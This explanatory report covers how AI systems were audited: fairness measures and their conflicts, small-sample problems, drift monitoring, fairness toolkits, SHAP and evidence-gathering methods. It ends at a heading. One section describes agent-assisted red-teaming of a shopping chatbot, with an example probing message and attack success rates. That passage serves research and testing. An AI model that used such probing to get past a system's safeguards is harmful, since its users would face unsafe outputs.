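The impact ratio takes no account of how many people applied. A significance test does, by estimating how often a gap at least this large would appear if the tool had really treated both groups alike. DCI Consulting (2010), a firm that advises employers, names the two tests that analysts most commonly use for adverse impact. One is Fisher's exact test, and the other is the *z* test, also known as the "two standard deviation" test:

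*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the overall selection rate. The tool passed 125 of 350 people, so *p* is 0.357, the denominator is 0.0518, and *z* = 0.10/0.0518 = 1.93. By convention, a gap is significant at the 5% level if *z* exceeds 1.96. This one falls just short, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 5.3% of the time if the two groups' true selection rates were equal.

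The same tool fails the four-fifths rule, but the difference in pass rates falls just short of statistical significance. If it had passed one fewer woman, *z* would have been 2.06 and it would have failed both tests. If twice as many people had applied and the pass rates had stayed the same, *z* would have been 2.73, but the impact ratio would still have been 0.75.

The opposite conflict is common with large numbers. If a company screened 20,000 men and 20,000 women and passed 40% of the men and 38% of the women, the impact ratio would be 0.95, well above the usual 0.8 threshold. But *z* would be about 4.1, so the gap would almost certainly not be due to chance.

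Under the guidelines, a gap that satisfies the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", while one that breaks the rule may be excused if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The guidelines set no figure for "small", so an auditor could argue that 350 applicants is or is not a small number, and defend either finding. The client would obviously prefer a finding of no adverse impact.

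### Why the measures conflict

Selection rates don't account for who was qualified, so researchers have proposed several fairness criteria that do. One requires equal true positive rates, and the hiring tool meets it because qualified men and qualified women both have a 70% chance of an interview. A stricter criterion, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates. The tool fails it because an unqualified man has a 10% chance of an interview and an unqualified woman has a 3.3% chance.

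The selection rates differ partly because half the men are qualified but only 40% of the women are. Statisticians call this share the base rate. With *b* for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate,

selection rate = TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)

The tool passes 40% of all male applicants (35% who are qualified and 5% who are not) and 30% of all female applicants (28% who are qualified and 2% who are not). Qualified applicants account for seven of the ten percentage points between the groups, although the tool passes qualified men and women at the same rate. Unqualified applicants account for the other three.

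An engineer could make the tool satisfy equalized odds by having it pass six more unqualified women, which would raise the women's false positive rate to 10%. These six extra errors would also raise the impact ratio to 0.85, enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule, but would lower the predictive value for women from 93% to 82%, below the men's 87.5%.

Alternatively, the engineer could aim for equal selection rates, which is called statistical or demographic parity. The tool would then need to pass 15 more women. If all 15 were qualified, the true positive rate would be 95% for women and 70% for men, and a rejected man would have grounds for complaint. If all 15 were unqualified, only 70% of the women who passed would be qualified.

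Better engineering cannot remove this conflict as long as the tool still makes errors. The predictive value depends on the base rate:

predictive value = TPR × *b* / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*))

If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, and some unqualified people are selected, the group with the lower base rate must have the lower predictive value. Its selection rate must also be lower, unless qualified people are no more likely to be selected than unqualified ones. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, published results of this kind in 2017. Dalhousie University's course page *Algorithmic bias & fairness frames* describes the conflict between these measures as a mathematical fact and "not a software bug to fix".

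ProPublica's finding about the reoffending score, which was based on false positive rates, had already led to such a dispute. Northpointe defended its product by comparing predictive values, which were similar for Black and white defendants. Both calculations could be correct because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

### Who counts as qualified?

The example assumes somebody knows who is qualified, which is seldom true in real hiring. An auditor can calculate selection rates from just the decisions and the applicants' group membership. True positive rates also require knowing how many rejected applicants would have done the job well, and the employer never sees those people at work. This is probably one reason the impact ratio became so common in hiring audits.

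Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately represents the population but also reflects real-world disparities. Suppose that "qualified" means "similar to people whom managers rated highly", and that managers underrated women. Some of the 90 "unqualified" women would then be good candidates, and the equal true positive rates of 70% would not show that the tool had rejected them. Pfohl and colleagues add that if the data is unrepresentative because of how people were selected into it, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the analyst states explicit assumptions about that selection. Hiring records, for example, are unrepresentative in this way because they show job performance only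 for people who were hired.

The auditor also has to decide which errors matter. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) explains that false positives and false negatives can harm different people, which is why the US standards agency NIST reported both when it tested facial recognition. A true positive rate of 70% is equivalent to a false negative rate of 30%, but reporting the false negative rate draws attention to the qualified applicants the tool rejected. Barocas and colleagues also warn that people may experience a system differently even when the chosen metrics show no gap.

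### Small groups

All these measures become unstable when a group is small, because one decision about one person can change the finding. Suppose eight more people apply, all from one ethnic minority, and the tool passes two of them. Their selection rate is 25%. Compared with the 40% rate for the men in the example, that gives an impact ratio of 0.63, a clear failure. If the tool had passed one more of them, the rate would have been 37.5% and the ratio 0.94, a clear pass.

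A 95% confidence interval for two successes out of eight, by Wilson's method, runs from about 7% to 59%. If the men's rate is taken as exact, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.18 to 1.48, so the data is compatible with both severe discrimination against the group and a strong preference for it. A significance test helps little, because Fisher's exact test would find a significant shortfall compared with the men's 80 successes out of 200 only if the tool had rejected all eight. A result of "no significant difference" for such a group is therefore almost no evidence of how the tool treats it.

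Small groups often went unmeasured for this reason. Alex Vaughan, chief science officer of pymetrics, was asked about transgender and intersex applicants in an interview for *Who Audits the Auditors?* He replied that the law did not require clients to assess very small classes, and that "sample size issues are very real" for them. Intersectional analysis makes the problem worse because dividing applicants into combined categories makes every group smaller.

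When the numbers are "too small to be reliable", the EEOC guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from the same procedure used in similar circumstances elsewhere. This is a partial remedy, since pooling the data works only if the tool and the applicants have stayed much the same.

Statisticians can also borrow information from other groups. One such method, empirical Bayes, combines a small group's own result with the overall result and gives the group's own data more weight as the group grows. For example, an analyst could add 20 imaginary applicants who pass at the overall rate of 36% to the eight real ones, though in practice the analyst would estimate the right number from the data. The impact ratio is then 0.82 if two of the eight pass and 0.91 if three do, so one decision moves it by 0.09 instead of 0.31. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance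 across intersectional subgroups* (2024) found that this method and two related ones gave substantially more accurate estimates than the usual separate calculation for each group.

The method makes estimates more stable by pulling a small group's result towards everyone else's, so if the tool does treat the group badly, the estimate will understate the harm. In the example, it lifts a failing ratio above the four-fifths threshold without any new evidence about the eight applicants. An auditor who uses the method should also report the raw counts.

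### Monitoring drift

An audit describes a system at one point in time, and the system's results may change afterwards even if nobody edits the code. Public-sector machine-learning practitioners whom Michael Veale and colleagues interviewed in 2018 listed changes in data over time, which engineers call drift, among their main difficulties.

Dashboards like those that auditors set up for clients detect it by comparing new figures with saved ones. For the model's inputs, one common measure is the population stability index, which lenders have long used to monitor credit scores. The analyst divides an input into categories and calculates

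PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is the share of people in category *i* in the original data and *a*ᵢ is the share now. If 60% of applicants had a degree when the developers trained the hiring tool and 45% have one now, the index is 0.09. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves a look and a value above 0.25 indicates a major change. These cut-offs are conventions, and a shift too small to reach them could still affect one group badly.

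Changes in inputs are quick to detect because the data arrives with each application. Changes in accuracy take longer to detect because the employer must wait to see how new employees perform. An auditor can recalculate the impact ratio every month, but the small-sample problem returns. If only 15 women apply in a month and the men's selection rate is 40%, one decision moves the ratio by 0.17, so a monitoring system with a fixed threshold will raise many false alarms.

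### How people chose the measures

The hiring tool passes or fails depending on which measure the auditor picks, so the choice needs a justification. Reid Blackman, chief executive of the consultancy Virtue, argued this in his interview for *Who Audits the Auditors?*: "You can't be fair according to all metrics at the same time". So somebody has to make an ethical decision about which metrics suit the case.

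In the example, an auditor who uses the impact ratio prioritizes similar chances for men and women, perhaps because past discrimination explains why fewer women have the listed qualifications. An auditor who uses true positive rates prioritizes equal treatment of people who are already qualified, and accepts that fewer women will get interviews. An employer may care most about predictive value, because interviews cost money. People can argue for any of these positions, but they cannot determine which is right from the calculations.

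Advice for practitioners at the time made the same point. RStudio's *Starting to think about AI Fairness* (2021), written for users of the company's statistical software, contrasted statistical parity with equal error rates and warned that choosing between them was not a simple technical decision. *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, recommended starting with social and policy goals and then finding the statistical measure that matches them.

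Company teams found that order hard to follow. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), Madaio, Egede and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed a product manager on each team and then led seven of the teams through two 90-minute workshops, in which each team planned a disaggregated evaluation of its own product. The participants were developers, designers and managers, not auditors, but a first-party auditor at the same companies would probably have faced similar pressures.

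Some teams had an obvious metric, such as word error rate for speech recognition, but most did not. A team that built a text-prediction feature usually counted how often people accepted its suggestions, but one member pointed out that "usage is not a success metric". The team had invented measures of output quality and of how catastrophic the failures were. Several teams that created new metrics could not agree whether to use them or the old ones for the fairness evaluation.

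The clearest conflict arose over a fraud-detection system. The fraud specialists wanted a strict model, which would catch more fraud but also accuse more honest people. The business side wanted a more flexible one that did not label almost every client a fraudster. One team member said that the argument "came close to becoming a literal fight" and that the team eventually gave in to the business side. The team's technical manager explained that "in our case the customer defines what is the best metric". The customers were the companies that ran the money-transfer platforms. The people sending money had no part in the decision, though they may well have benefited from the more flexible model.

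Teams also had to choose which groups to compare, and this caused more debate than any other part of the workshops. Madaio and colleagues identified four considerations that guided them:

- How severe the harm seemed. Some participants proposed multiplying severity by the number of users affected, which would tend to put small groups last.
- How easy it was to collect data or fix the problem. One team mentioned speakers of British English because it could help them quickly, although they were unlikely to be the worst served.
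- How bad the publicity would be. Participants imagined newspaper headlines or posts going viral, which favours groups that can make themselves heard.
- How much the group mattered to the business. Companies launched products in their most valuable markets first, and fairness work tended to follow the same order.

Few teams had a regular way to consult affected people other than customers and users, so teams relied on their own experience. Several considered testing on data from their colleagues because privacy rules made other demographic data hard to obtain. One participant recognized that such data would come only from "people who type like us, talk like us". Many participants wanted the company to give them a standard list of groups to consider. Managers wanted evidence of harm before they would pay for an evaluation, but teams needed the evaluation to get that evidence.

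The study covered only three companies, six of the seven workshop teams worked on language products, and the teams planned evaluations but did not carry them out. None of the teams had discussed the workshop topics in the two to six weeks between sessions, although the researchers had encouraged them to. The teams were volunteers, so others may well have done less.

A writer on the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2025) objects that people choose fairness metrics for essentially random social reasons, and that the choice then settles moral trade-offs in advance. In the Madaio study, however, the reasons mostly followed the interests of paying customers, so they were not very random. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews with practitioners across 23 countries, concludes that teams still need to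 agree with the people concerned on what fairness means in each case and how to measure it.

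## Which software did auditors use?

Most AI auditors in the early 2020s combined ready-made software with tools of their own. *Who Audits the Auditors?* asked auditors about specific products, such as AI Fairness 360, SciKit Fairness and Parity, and 38% said they used none of those listed. Only 7% (the imprecise figure discussed earlier) followed a standardised framework and set of tools. Most said theirs were custom-built, often for one kind of case.

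Most auditors (62%) used at least one ready-made tool, and 38% used none, so a typical auditor probably took some calculations from a library and wrote the rest of the code. The 38% is imprecise. If all 56 auditors answered, it represents 21 people, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 51%. The question was about audit products, so an auditor who did everything in a spreadsheet or a general statistics package could truthfully have answered "none".

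### What the tools take in and give out

| Tool | What the user supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360, from IBM | A dataset or a model's decisions, the favourable outcome, and the groups to compare | Measures of bias, and methods for changing the data, the model or the decisions |
| Fairlearn, begun at Microsoft | Decisions, true outcomes, group membership and a choice of metrics | Each metric for each group, with differences and ratios, and methods for adjusting the model |
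| Aequitas, from the University of Chicago | A table with each person's decision, true outcome and groups | A comparison of each group with a reference group, with a pass or fail for each measure |
| SHAP | A model and data about the people it assesses | The contribution of each input to each person's score |
| Model card | The developers' knowledge and test results | A short document on intended use, performance and limits |
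| Checklist | The product team's answers | A record of what the team did and left undone |
| Monitoring service | A continuing feed of the model's inputs and decisions | Dashboards and alerts |

AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas are fairness toolkits, software libraries that compute differences in a model's results between groups. For the invented hiring tool from the previous section, which passed 40% of the men and 30% of the women, Fairlearn would return a difference of 0.10 and a ratio of 0.75 between the two selection rates. The auditor would have to interpret these numbers.

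Aequitas also marks measures as pass or fail. By default, a measure passes if one group's figure is between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference group's. With men as the reference group, the hiring tool fails on selection rate (0.75) and passes on true positive rate (1.0). It also passes on predictive value, because 93.3% of the women it selects are qualified, compared with 87.5% of the men, a ratio of 1.07. Aequitas can express the same fact as a false discovery rate, the share of selected people who are unqualified. That rate is 6.7% for women and 12.5% for men, a ratio of 0.53, so the tool fails. An auditor who reported only these pass or fail results could truthfully write that the tool passed or that it failed, depending on which of the two measures they used.

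AI Fairness 360 includes several methods for reducing the bias it measures. One of them, reweighing, gives some people in the training data more weight than others. Suppose the training data had the same make-up as the applicants in the example, with half of the men qualified but only 40% of the women. Reweighing would count each qualified woman as 1.14 people and each qualified man as 0.91, and adjust the unqualified people in the opposite direction, so that about 46% of each group was qualified. If managers had underrated women, the new weights would offset some of their error, but if the ratings were accurate, the developers would be training the model on data that misstated how many men and women were qualified. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the auditor can't use the software to tell which one applies.

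All three toolkits need data on which group each person belongs to, and many of their measures also need the true outcome. Auditors often couldn't get this data.

Model cards and checklists require no calculation, and their value depends on how honestly and carefully people fill them in. Microsoft developed its AI Fairness Checklist with practitioners, and the US Government Accountability Office published a framework of questions specifically for auditors. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the checklist and the framework as unusual because they cover a system's whole life, from the decision to build it to monitoring after launch. Model cards have a narrower focus, and research cited in the paper found that their emphasis on accuracy leads people to overlook other harms, although the cards are also meant for the communities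 that a system affects.

Some firms sold monitoring dashboards by subscription. Sellers used the word "tool" broadly. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance products, announced that the OECD had accepted several of its tools into a public catalogue. One was a software platform for governance, risk and compliance. The others included bias audits under New York City's hiring law and custom risk audits, both of which are professional services. The company describes its bias audits as "fully independent and impartial". A client that also bought the platform would rely on the same company for its controls and for an opinion on the results.

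### SHAP and its critics

Auditors use SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, to find out which inputs led to a particular score. Of the performance analysis tools that Ojewale and colleagues catalogued, it was the most popular on the code-sharing site GitHub. SHAP is based on a method from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for fairly dividing a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. SHAP uses this method to divide a score among the inputs.

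Suppose a hiring model scores applicants on experience and education. The average score is 50, and one applicant scores 80, so there are 30 points to explain. Her expected score would be 60 given only her experience, and 65 given only her education. Experience adds 10 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes after education, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 12.5. Education adds 15 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 17.5. The two values add up to the 30 points.

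With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order. For input *i* out of *n*, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only those inputs are known. With 20 inputs there are more than 500,000 such sets for each value, so the software usually estimates the answer or takes shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

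Most models can't run with inputs missing, so to calculate *v*(*S*), the software typically fills the gaps with values from other people. It may then score people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of experience. A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that this is a general problem with tests that vary a model's inputs, because the altered inputs "might not be realistic combinations of features".

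SHAP also divides credit only among the inputs the model receives. If the hiring model has no field for sex but gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks, sex gets no credit, even if most of those applicants are women. A SHAP chart that doesn't list sex is therefore not evidence that the model treats women fairly.

In a 2020 critique cited by Ojewale and colleagues, Indra Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argue that people easily misuse Shapley values. They say the values may be unsuitable for judging whether a procedure was just or for advising people how to get a different result. In the example, for instance, education has a value of 17.5, but that isn't how many points the applicant would lose without her degree. Her expected score is already 20 points lower when her education is unknown, and it could be lower still if the model's input showed that she had no degree.

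A data scientist who wants to know why a model relies so heavily on postcodes can still learn something from SHAP, and these criticisms don't mean that its arithmetic is wrong. The danger is that an auditor will present a SHAP chart as an answer to a legal or moral question. This concern seems realistic because earlier studies cited by Kuehnert and colleagues found that developers can rely too much on explanation tools, and official guidance often recommends SHAP and similar methods.

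### The catalogue of 390 tools

Ojewale and colleagues sorted the tools they found into seven stages of an audit. They counted 390 tools in the first version of their paper, from February 2024, and 435 in the final version. The figures here come from the first version.

| Stage | Tools | What they help auditors do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | 43 | Find systems to audit and harms to look for | AI Incident Database |
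| Standards identification and management | 184 | Decide what to check against, and document it | Model cards |
| Transparency infrastructure | 12 | Use access that the system's operator provides | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Data collection | 42 | Gather evidence independently | Selenium, which automates a web browser |
| Performance analysis | 116 | Measure and explain what a model does | Fairlearn |
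| Audit communication | 2 | Present results to a wider audience | Google's Facets |
| Advocacy | 13 | Campaign for change after an audit | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

The counts add up to 412, presumably because some tools belong to more than one stage. The four stages for setting standards, getting evidence and measuring performance contain about six times as many tools as the other three. Developers had built plenty of software for examining a system but very little for choosing which system to examine or for getting the results acted on. Both tools for communicating results visualise datasets. The researchers found no registry where auditors could publish their reports.

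The largest category, tools for standards, includes 75 statements of principles, mostly from non-profits and governments, and 41 checklists and similar self-assessments. Only 8% of the tools in this category included any code or data. A list of principles may help an auditor choose criteria, but counting it alongside software such as Fairlearn makes the supply of working tools look larger than it was. Only six tools offered a way to develop standards together with the people affected.

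Among the performance analysis tools, 63 measured accuracy or safety, 33 explained models, 27 measured fairness and only two were for qualitative analysis. Several auditors complained that the available tools and checklists focused too much on fairness, which is a little puzzling given that the catalogue of 390 tools had only 27 for fairness. They may have been reacting to the best-known toolkits, or to the standards documents, which they also found too narrow.

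The catalogue shows which tools were available, not which ones auditors used. It covers only publicly listed tools, 77.9% of which were free and open-source. It omits the private code that auditors wrote for themselves, which, judging by the survey, was a large part of their software.

### Why auditors built their own

Existing tools sometimes didn't fit auditors' needs. An in-house auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that an open-source tool is very different from a pipeline that handles data on millions of users every day. The government auditor said that trying to use existing tools would have complicated the work. Another government official, who wanted to assess explainability, privacy and transparency, had to find and combine separate open-source tools, which required enough expertise to know what to look for.

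The in-house auditor also had a political reason. Because the auditor's team had built the infrastructure for testing the company's algorithms, other departments couldn't simply ask somebody else for a second opinion. "If you can control the data sources", the auditor said, "that gives you power." This control may help an internal audit team with little formal authority, but it also means that nobody else in the company can easily check the team's results.

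Many popular tools implemented a narrow set of fairness definitions and explanation methods from academic research. Auditors who wanted to know whether a product worked at all, protected privacy, or gave people a way to challenge a decision found much less help. Ojewale and colleagues connect this gap to audit washing, the use of a weak or misdescribed audit to make a system look acceptable. For example, a company could use an accuracy tool that works correctly to test software that claims to predict "criminality" from people's faces, and publish the results, without anyone asking whether such software should exist. A homemade tool could be misused in the same way, though its maker at least has to decide what to measure.

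Doubts about validity went beyond SHAP. An auditor at a technology start-up was not convinced that some methods in monitoring and validation tools were valid, and worried that using simulated data might be an academic exercise. Users could settle some doubts by inspecting a tool's code, but this was hardest for explanation tools, where they most needed to do it. Of the explanation tools in the catalogue, 42.4% were proprietary, compared with 22.1% of all tools.

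Tools also went out of date. Many depended on their original developers. A journalist suggested giving tools expiry dates so that people wouldn't get wrong results from old versions. Some of the larger projects had more support. For example, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software, hosts AI Fairness 360. Interviewees wanted funders to pay for maintenance as well as new tools.

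The biggest gap may have been in software for managing and processing data. The researchers found no tool designed to help auditors do this. Yet the government auditor estimated that 90% of the work consisted of figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, whether it made sense to join them, and which metrics they could support. An auditor at a technology company said that most of the value of data infrastructure "is literally cleaning data". A toolkit that computes fairness metrics quickly saves little time if preparing the data takes weeks.

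Custom tools solved these problems, but an outsider can't easily repeat an audit that relied on private code, and two auditors with different code may get different answers from the same data. Many interviewees wanted more standardisation for reasons like these. Some asked for templates with built-in frameworks, and one wanted help choosing among existing tools. They wanted shared standards that were also specific to their own cases, and a single framework may not be able to provide both.

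### Studies of toolkit use

Research on product teams supports much of what the auditors said. In a 2019 study, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 machine-learning practitioners and surveyed 267. The interviewees usually saw data collection as the best place to intervene, while academic work at the time focused on correcting models and mostly took the training data as given. A fairness toolkit could show them that a model performed worse for one group, but they needed to know what data to collect next. Many also worked on products such as chatbots and search engines, where there may be no single yes-or-no decision to compare. Citing this study, *Who Audits the Auditors?* concludes that developers rarely designed bias tools with practitioners' real problems in mind.

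Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six open-source fairness toolkits in 2021, then consulted practitioners through a focus group, interviews and a survey. They found gaps between what the toolkits offered and what commercial teams needed. For instance, the toolkits worked better for models that sort people into categories than for models that predict an amount, such as a credit limit, so an auditor of insurance prices would have had to write some of the calculations from scratch.

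Both studies rely on what people recalled. In 2022 Wesley Hanwen Deng and colleagues asked industry practitioners to think aloud as they worked with fairness toolkits. The practitioners needed more help applying the toolkits to their own products and discussing the results with colleagues who were not data scientists. Observing the work gives better evidence because the researchers could see where people got stuck, though people may try harder when somebody is watching.

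The three studies agree, but they are not independent, because Deng's co-authors include Holstein, Lee and Singh. Most participants built systems and did not audit them for a living, so their experience is most relevant to first-party auditors. Journalists, for example, rarely had access to a model that they could load into a toolkit.

It is also unclear whether using these tools improves AI systems. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of such tools. Most of the evaluations concerned usability, and they largely neglected effectiveness, meaning whether a tool changes how people develop AI.

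### More tools, but little validation

By 2025 there were still plenty of tools, and little proof that they worked. Kuehnert and colleagues searched the literature and selected 226 tools for responsible AI. Only 82 of them, or 36.3%, came with any evidence that their makers had checked usability or effectiveness. (The paper gives the number without such evidence as 151, but the remainder is 144, which also matches its percentage.)

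The reviewers accepted weak evidence of validation. A pilot in a real organisation counted, but so did a test of the code or a hypothetical case study. Model cards, for example, qualified with two hypothetical cases. However, the reviewers considered only evidence mentioned in each tool's own documentation, so a tool could count as unvalidated even if other researchers had tested it later. They justify this by arguing that busy organisations are unlikely to search for further evidence.

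Of the 82 validated tools, 78.0% addressed developers' work, but only 18.3% addressed an organisation's leaders, 11.0% the people who use a system's output, and 9.8% the communities the system affects. More tools covered statistical modelling (59.8%) than monitoring after launch (26.8%) or initially deciding whether the system was worth building (17.1%).

The fall from 390 tools to 226 is not evidence of a decline, because Kuehnert and colleagues excluded statements of principles, which made up a large part of the earlier catalogue, and very specific techniques, such as a single method of explanation. They also drew candidates from earlier reviews, including the one by Ojewale and colleagues, so the two studies overlap. Their agreement that technical tools dominate is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the studies were independent.

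Technical tools also don't cover how people use a model's scores. AI Fairness 360 can help make the scores fairer, but at a child abuse hotline cited by Kuehnert and colleagues, researchers found that different call workers made different decisions from the same algorithmic output. Senior staff were more likely to refer a case for investigation.

*Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop paper based on 35 interviews with practitioners and more than 400 tools, criticises evaluation tools for often relying on one language and on tests with no realistic context. A chatbot could pass such a test in English but behave quite differently in another language.

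### AI agents as audit assistants

Generative AI has also changed what auditors need from software. A toolkit can compare the scores a hiring model gives applicants, but a chatbot can produce almost any text in response to almost any question, and somebody has to think of the questions that will make it fail. Many chatbot auditors therefore use red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

Auditors can recruit ordinary users, who may notice problems that experts overlook. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a system that guides users through investigating, discussing and reporting harmful or biased images from a text-to-image model. In a three-week study, 45 users tried it on Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator. The researchers then interviewed ten industry practitioners about the design and the users' reports. Practitioners found the reports useful enough to consider adding them to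 their regular evaluations.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, added AI agents to this kind of audit. Three of the authors work at eBay, and the system under test was a shopping assistant that the researchers built for the study. After 15 consultation sessions with practitioners, they divided the work as follows:

1. An agent suggests messages that might cause a failure. One example asks which supplements could replace a diabetic parent's unaffordable medication. The auditor can send, edit or ignore each suggestion.
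2. The auditor reads the assistant's replies and decides, without help, whether to press further.
3. A second agent reads the whole conversation and flags possible failures, such as an invented product specification. The auditor confirms or dismisses them.
4. A third agent drafts the report, and the auditor revises and submits it.
5. A fourth agent groups the reports from many audits, and the company's staff decide which findings matter.

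Seventy-one auditors worked both with and without the agents. With the agents, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks. That is a large improvement, at least for finding failures in one simple assistant. The agents' suggestions introduced auditors to new strategies but sometimes steered or narrowed what they tried next.

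The results for judgement were less encouraging. Park and colleagues had deliberately left the final decision about each failure to a person, but auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. Some of those drafts may have needed no change, but readers can't tell from a person's name on a report whether that person weighed the evidence.

Another risk, which Park and colleagues acknowledge, is that automated attackers may reproduce the blind spots of the models they test. All four agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the shopping assistant also ran on Gemini 2.5. If the assistant and the agent checking it have both learned the same false claim about a supplement, the agent may not flag it, and an auditor who trusts the agent will miss it too.

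The researchers also showed the audit records to four practitioners who work on responsible AI. As well as seeing what had failed, the practitioners wanted to know how thoroughly the auditors had covered each type of attack, and whether a successful attack could be repeated after engineers had fixed the problem. They also regarded the auditing agents as AI systems that somebody would have to maintain and evaluate.

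## How did auditors get the evidence they needed?

An AI auditor's method depended heavily on what the company would share. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors lacked access they needed, but no first-party auditor did, so a contract did not guarantee access. Of the 43 auditors who answered a question about unmet needs, 17 lacked access to the system's outputs or decisions, 15 to its technical inputs, and ten to the people who had built or deployed it. Companies seem to have found it easier to arrange interviews than to hand over data, which may be one reason hired auditors relied so much on interviews and documents.

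Auditors who couldn't get the company's data had to collect their own.

| Source of evidence | What the auditor gets | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal data and code | Real decisions, training data, program code | Why a system behaves as it does, and faults before launch | Effects that the company never recorded |
| Company-run interface | Answers to queries, or selected data | How a system responds to many inputs | Anything the company left out |
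| Scraping | Copies of web pages | What a site displays publicly | What it shows to individual users |
| Sock puppets | Results shown to fake accounts | Whether changing one detail changes the result | How many real users are affected |
| Data donation | What real users see | What a system shows to actual people | Why it shows them that |
| Records requests | Files held by public bodies | Official decisions, and sometimes what happened afterwards | Most systems in private use |

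### Evidence from the company

An auditor with internal access can compare decisions about real people, read the code and ask a developer about anything odd. For example, when the hiring-software company pymetrics hired the computer scientists Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, they examined its code and tested its product on deliberately biased data. Even with access to the data, one government auditor spent 90% of the work making sense of tables and columns. Auditors also told Ojewale and colleagues that they spent a lot of time reading documentation and asking for information missing from it.

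Some companies give outsiders narrower access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. This saves auditors a great deal of work, but the company decides what data they get. Interviewees complained that companies often didn't say how they had sampled the data or which version of a model had produced it. Companies also commonly asked auditors to explain their purpose before granting access, so a company could learn what an auditor was looking for before the test began. One civil society auditor thought that the people given access were usually those "willing to say nice things" about the technology.

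Facebook's record explains some of this distrust. In 2018 it promised academics more than a petabyte of data through a project called Social Science One. According to The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021), the researchers waited more than 18 months for a very limited dataset and access to CrowdTangle, an analytics service that Facebook owned. CrowdTangle counted reactions, comments and shares on public posts, but not how many times Facebook had shown each post. Facebook publicly criticised journalists who used CrowdTangle to judge what was popular, saying they needed viewing figures, which it did not publish. Its parent company, Meta, closed CrowdTangle in 2024.

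Auditors lost access to other interfaces when these became too expensive. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that Reddit had begun to charge for its API and that Twitter's prices were "astronomical". The auditor blamed AI developers, who had been scraping both sites for training data.

### Scrapers, fake accounts and public records

A scraper is a program that copies information from web pages. Templates exist, but a journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that auditors almost always have to customise them and then do a "huge amount" of work to keep them running, because scrapers "break all the time". Partial failures are more dangerous than obvious breakdowns, which only delay the work. If a scraper misses the advertisements on a redesigned page, the site will appear to have fewer advertisements than it does.

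Auditors can find out what a site shows a particular kind of user by creating fake accounts, known as sock puppets, and automating them with software such as Selenium. Scraping public pages doesn't reveal this. The idea comes from older studies of discrimination. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) explains that researchers sent pairs of testers who differed only in a trait such as ethnicity to the same landlords and recorded any differences in treatment. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed similar tests for algorithms.

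Two identical accounts can still get different results, because sites change from minute to minute and try out new designs on some of their users. A careful auditor therefore also runs pairs with no difference between them:

effect of the detail ≈ average difference between mismatched pairs − average difference between identical pairs

Suppose each account receives 100 job advertisements. If pairs of identical accounts differ in 12 advertisements on average, and pairs that differ only in the user's stated sex differ in 30, then the difference in stated sex accounts for about 18. An auditor who hadn't compared identical accounts would have attributed all 30 to stated sex.

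This control over the details makes sock puppets good evidence of what causes a system's behaviour, but they don't act like real people. The Wall Street Journal's 100 TikTok accounts, for instance, could show how the app responded to the behaviour that journalists had programmed, but not how many real teenagers behave that way. Diakopoulos considers data donated by real people better evidence for this reason, and points out that it is harder for a company to dispute.

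Neither method usually reveals whether a decision was correct, but public records sometimes do. ProPublica used a records request to get the reoffending risk scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then matched the names to later criminal records. It never saw Northpointe's formula for the scores, but it could calculate false positive rates because it had both the predictions and the outcomes. This worked because a public body used the scores and the county kept public arrest records. Websites such as MuckRock help people file such requests, but freedom of information laws generally don't oblige private employers to answer them.

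### Citizen Browser

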